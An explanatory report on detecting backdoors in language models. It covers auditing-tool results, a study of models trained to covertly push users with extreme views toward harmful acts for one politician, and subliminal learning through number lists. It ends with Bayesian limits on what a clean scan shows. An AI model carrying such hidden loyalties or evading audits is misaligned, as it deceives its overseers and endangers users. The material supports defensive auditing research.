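| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models, but none beat the best tools that used only text. Some made the agent perform worse. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these claims. In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the agent misread it. For example, the agent mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation for ordinary flattery.

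How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on that group by more than about two percentage points. A developer can't know which group a real intruder's model would resemble.

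These figures can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in a real investigation, where somebody has to act on a single conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops during ordinary training.

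### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested a harder kind of backdoor, one with no fixed trigger string. They trained three language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held certain extreme views, and otherwise behaved normally. In held-out conversations with such users, the models did so about 70% of the time.

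The researchers then audited the models as an outsider might, using only text. They varied what the auditor knew in advance and tried five techniques, with 30 replies for each technique, model and level of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that activates the loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
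| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

By the rule of three, zero successes in 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the zeros are consistent across techniques and models. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also couldn't reliably distinguish these models from clean ones until it had information identifying both the politician and the kind of user.

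With all that information, false alarms became a problem. The behaviour appeared in 40% of Petri's conversations with the smallest trained model, but similar-looking answers appeared in 70% of its conversations with an untrained model of the same size. Extreme prompts can get bad answers from a model that has not been tampered with. The researchers therefore repeated one audit of the 7-billion-weight model with the names of four other politicians. They found apparent loyalty in 18% of replies for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others, which is much better evidence than the 18% alone.

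An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of person and activating condition. With 1,000 people, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take two million conversations, and the auditor might still leave out the right combination.

Comparing ordinary behaviour with an earlier model wouldn't have helped much either, because the trained models' predictions on everyday conversations were almost identical to the originals'. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods using internal activations may do better, but they didn't test any.

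### Inspecting the data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished models. They mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions, drew 100 conversations from each mixture, and had an AI model rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of harmful conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
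| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even one correct alarm could start an investigation that exposes the rest. But the samples would have contained roughly 12, 6 and 3 harmful conversations, so only about a third to a half of them received the top rating. Two ordinary conversations in each sample also received it. At that rate, a clean set of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. In the study where 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly have contained none of them.

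A more basic objection is that harmful data may not look harmful to any reader. Cloud and others (2025) reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and their own attempts to find out when the effect occurs.

In a typical version, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat", although a person reading its training data would find no mention of cats.

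#### When the effect appears

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5, a smaller model with public weights. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen2.5, and they found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Even in Qwen2.5, some preferences didn't transfer, such as one for dolphins.

The effect also depended on how many weights the researchers trained. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was weak or absent with too few or too many added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

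Finally, to show the teacher's preference, the student usually had to see the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in testing as in training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning with Qwen's usual system prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% when tested with that prompt, but only to 12.9% without it. A second student, trained and tested with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the researchers tested that student with Qwen's usual prompt instead, the figure was only 0.9%.

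Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings and context. That is reassuring for a developer that trains all of its model's weights, but those factors may not fully explain the effect. In the original experiments, it was most reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

The experiments show that training data can make a model prefer wolves even if none of it mentions them, so an inspector can't rule out such a preference just by reading the data. The developer could make a stronger claim if it recorded which model generated any artificial training data, and with what instructions, because an inspector could then notice that the teacher model preferred wolves. Someone who tests the finished model without the system prompt used in training could also miss a trait that appears in half of the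 model's answers to real users.

### From "nothing found" to "no backdoor"

Suppose the developer runs Microsoft's scanner on its 70-billion-weight model after the break-in and gets no alarm. In the published test, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and correctly passed all 13 clean ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean scan is therefore

(5/41) / (13/13) ≈ 0.12

If the probability of a backdoor was 5% before the scan, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6% by Bayes' rule. If it was 50%, because an intruder is known to have reached the training machines, it falls to about 11%.

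These figures are uncertain because they come from small samples. With 36 detections out of 41, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 74% to 96%. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. If both rates were at the unfavourable ends of these ranges, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.33, and a prior of 5% would fall only to 1.7%.

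A larger problem is that all 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed output. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% and its confidence interval apply only to how consistently the scanner finds that kind of backdoor in different models. The models were also smaller than the developer's. The largest had 14 billion weights, a fifth as many.

To see how much this matters, divide the 5% prior into two parts. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a backdoor like the ones in the test, and a 3% chance of some other kind, such as a loyalty without a fixed trigger. Nobody has measured how well the scanner finds those, so assume that it misses them all:

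| | Before the scan | Chance of a clean scan | After a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger and fixed output | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Some other backdoor | 3% | 100% | 3.1% |
| No backdoor | 95% | 100% | 96.7% |

The total probability of a backdoor falls from 5% to 3.3%, not to 0.6%. The scan was worth running because it nearly ruled out the kind of backdoor it was built to find. But more than 90% of the remaining risk comes from other kinds, and running the same scanner again wouldn't reduce that risk.

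Assuming that a scanner detects no backdoors may be too pessimistic, and the developer can measure the detection rate instead. It could make copies of its own model, have one team plant several kinds of backdoor in some of them, and have another team scan all the copies without knowing which are which. The clean copies should undergo the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, as in *TokenScanner*'s comparison, so that the scanner can't succeed merely by detecting fine-tuning. This would show how the scanner performs on a model of the right size and on more than one kind of backdoor, though a real attacker could still choose a kind that the team didn't think of.

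Until it has such results, the developer can accurately say that it scanned the released weight file with a named version of the scanner and found no working trigger. It should add that in published tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that each had one fixed trigger and one fixed output. The scan doesn't support a claim that the model contains no backdoor.
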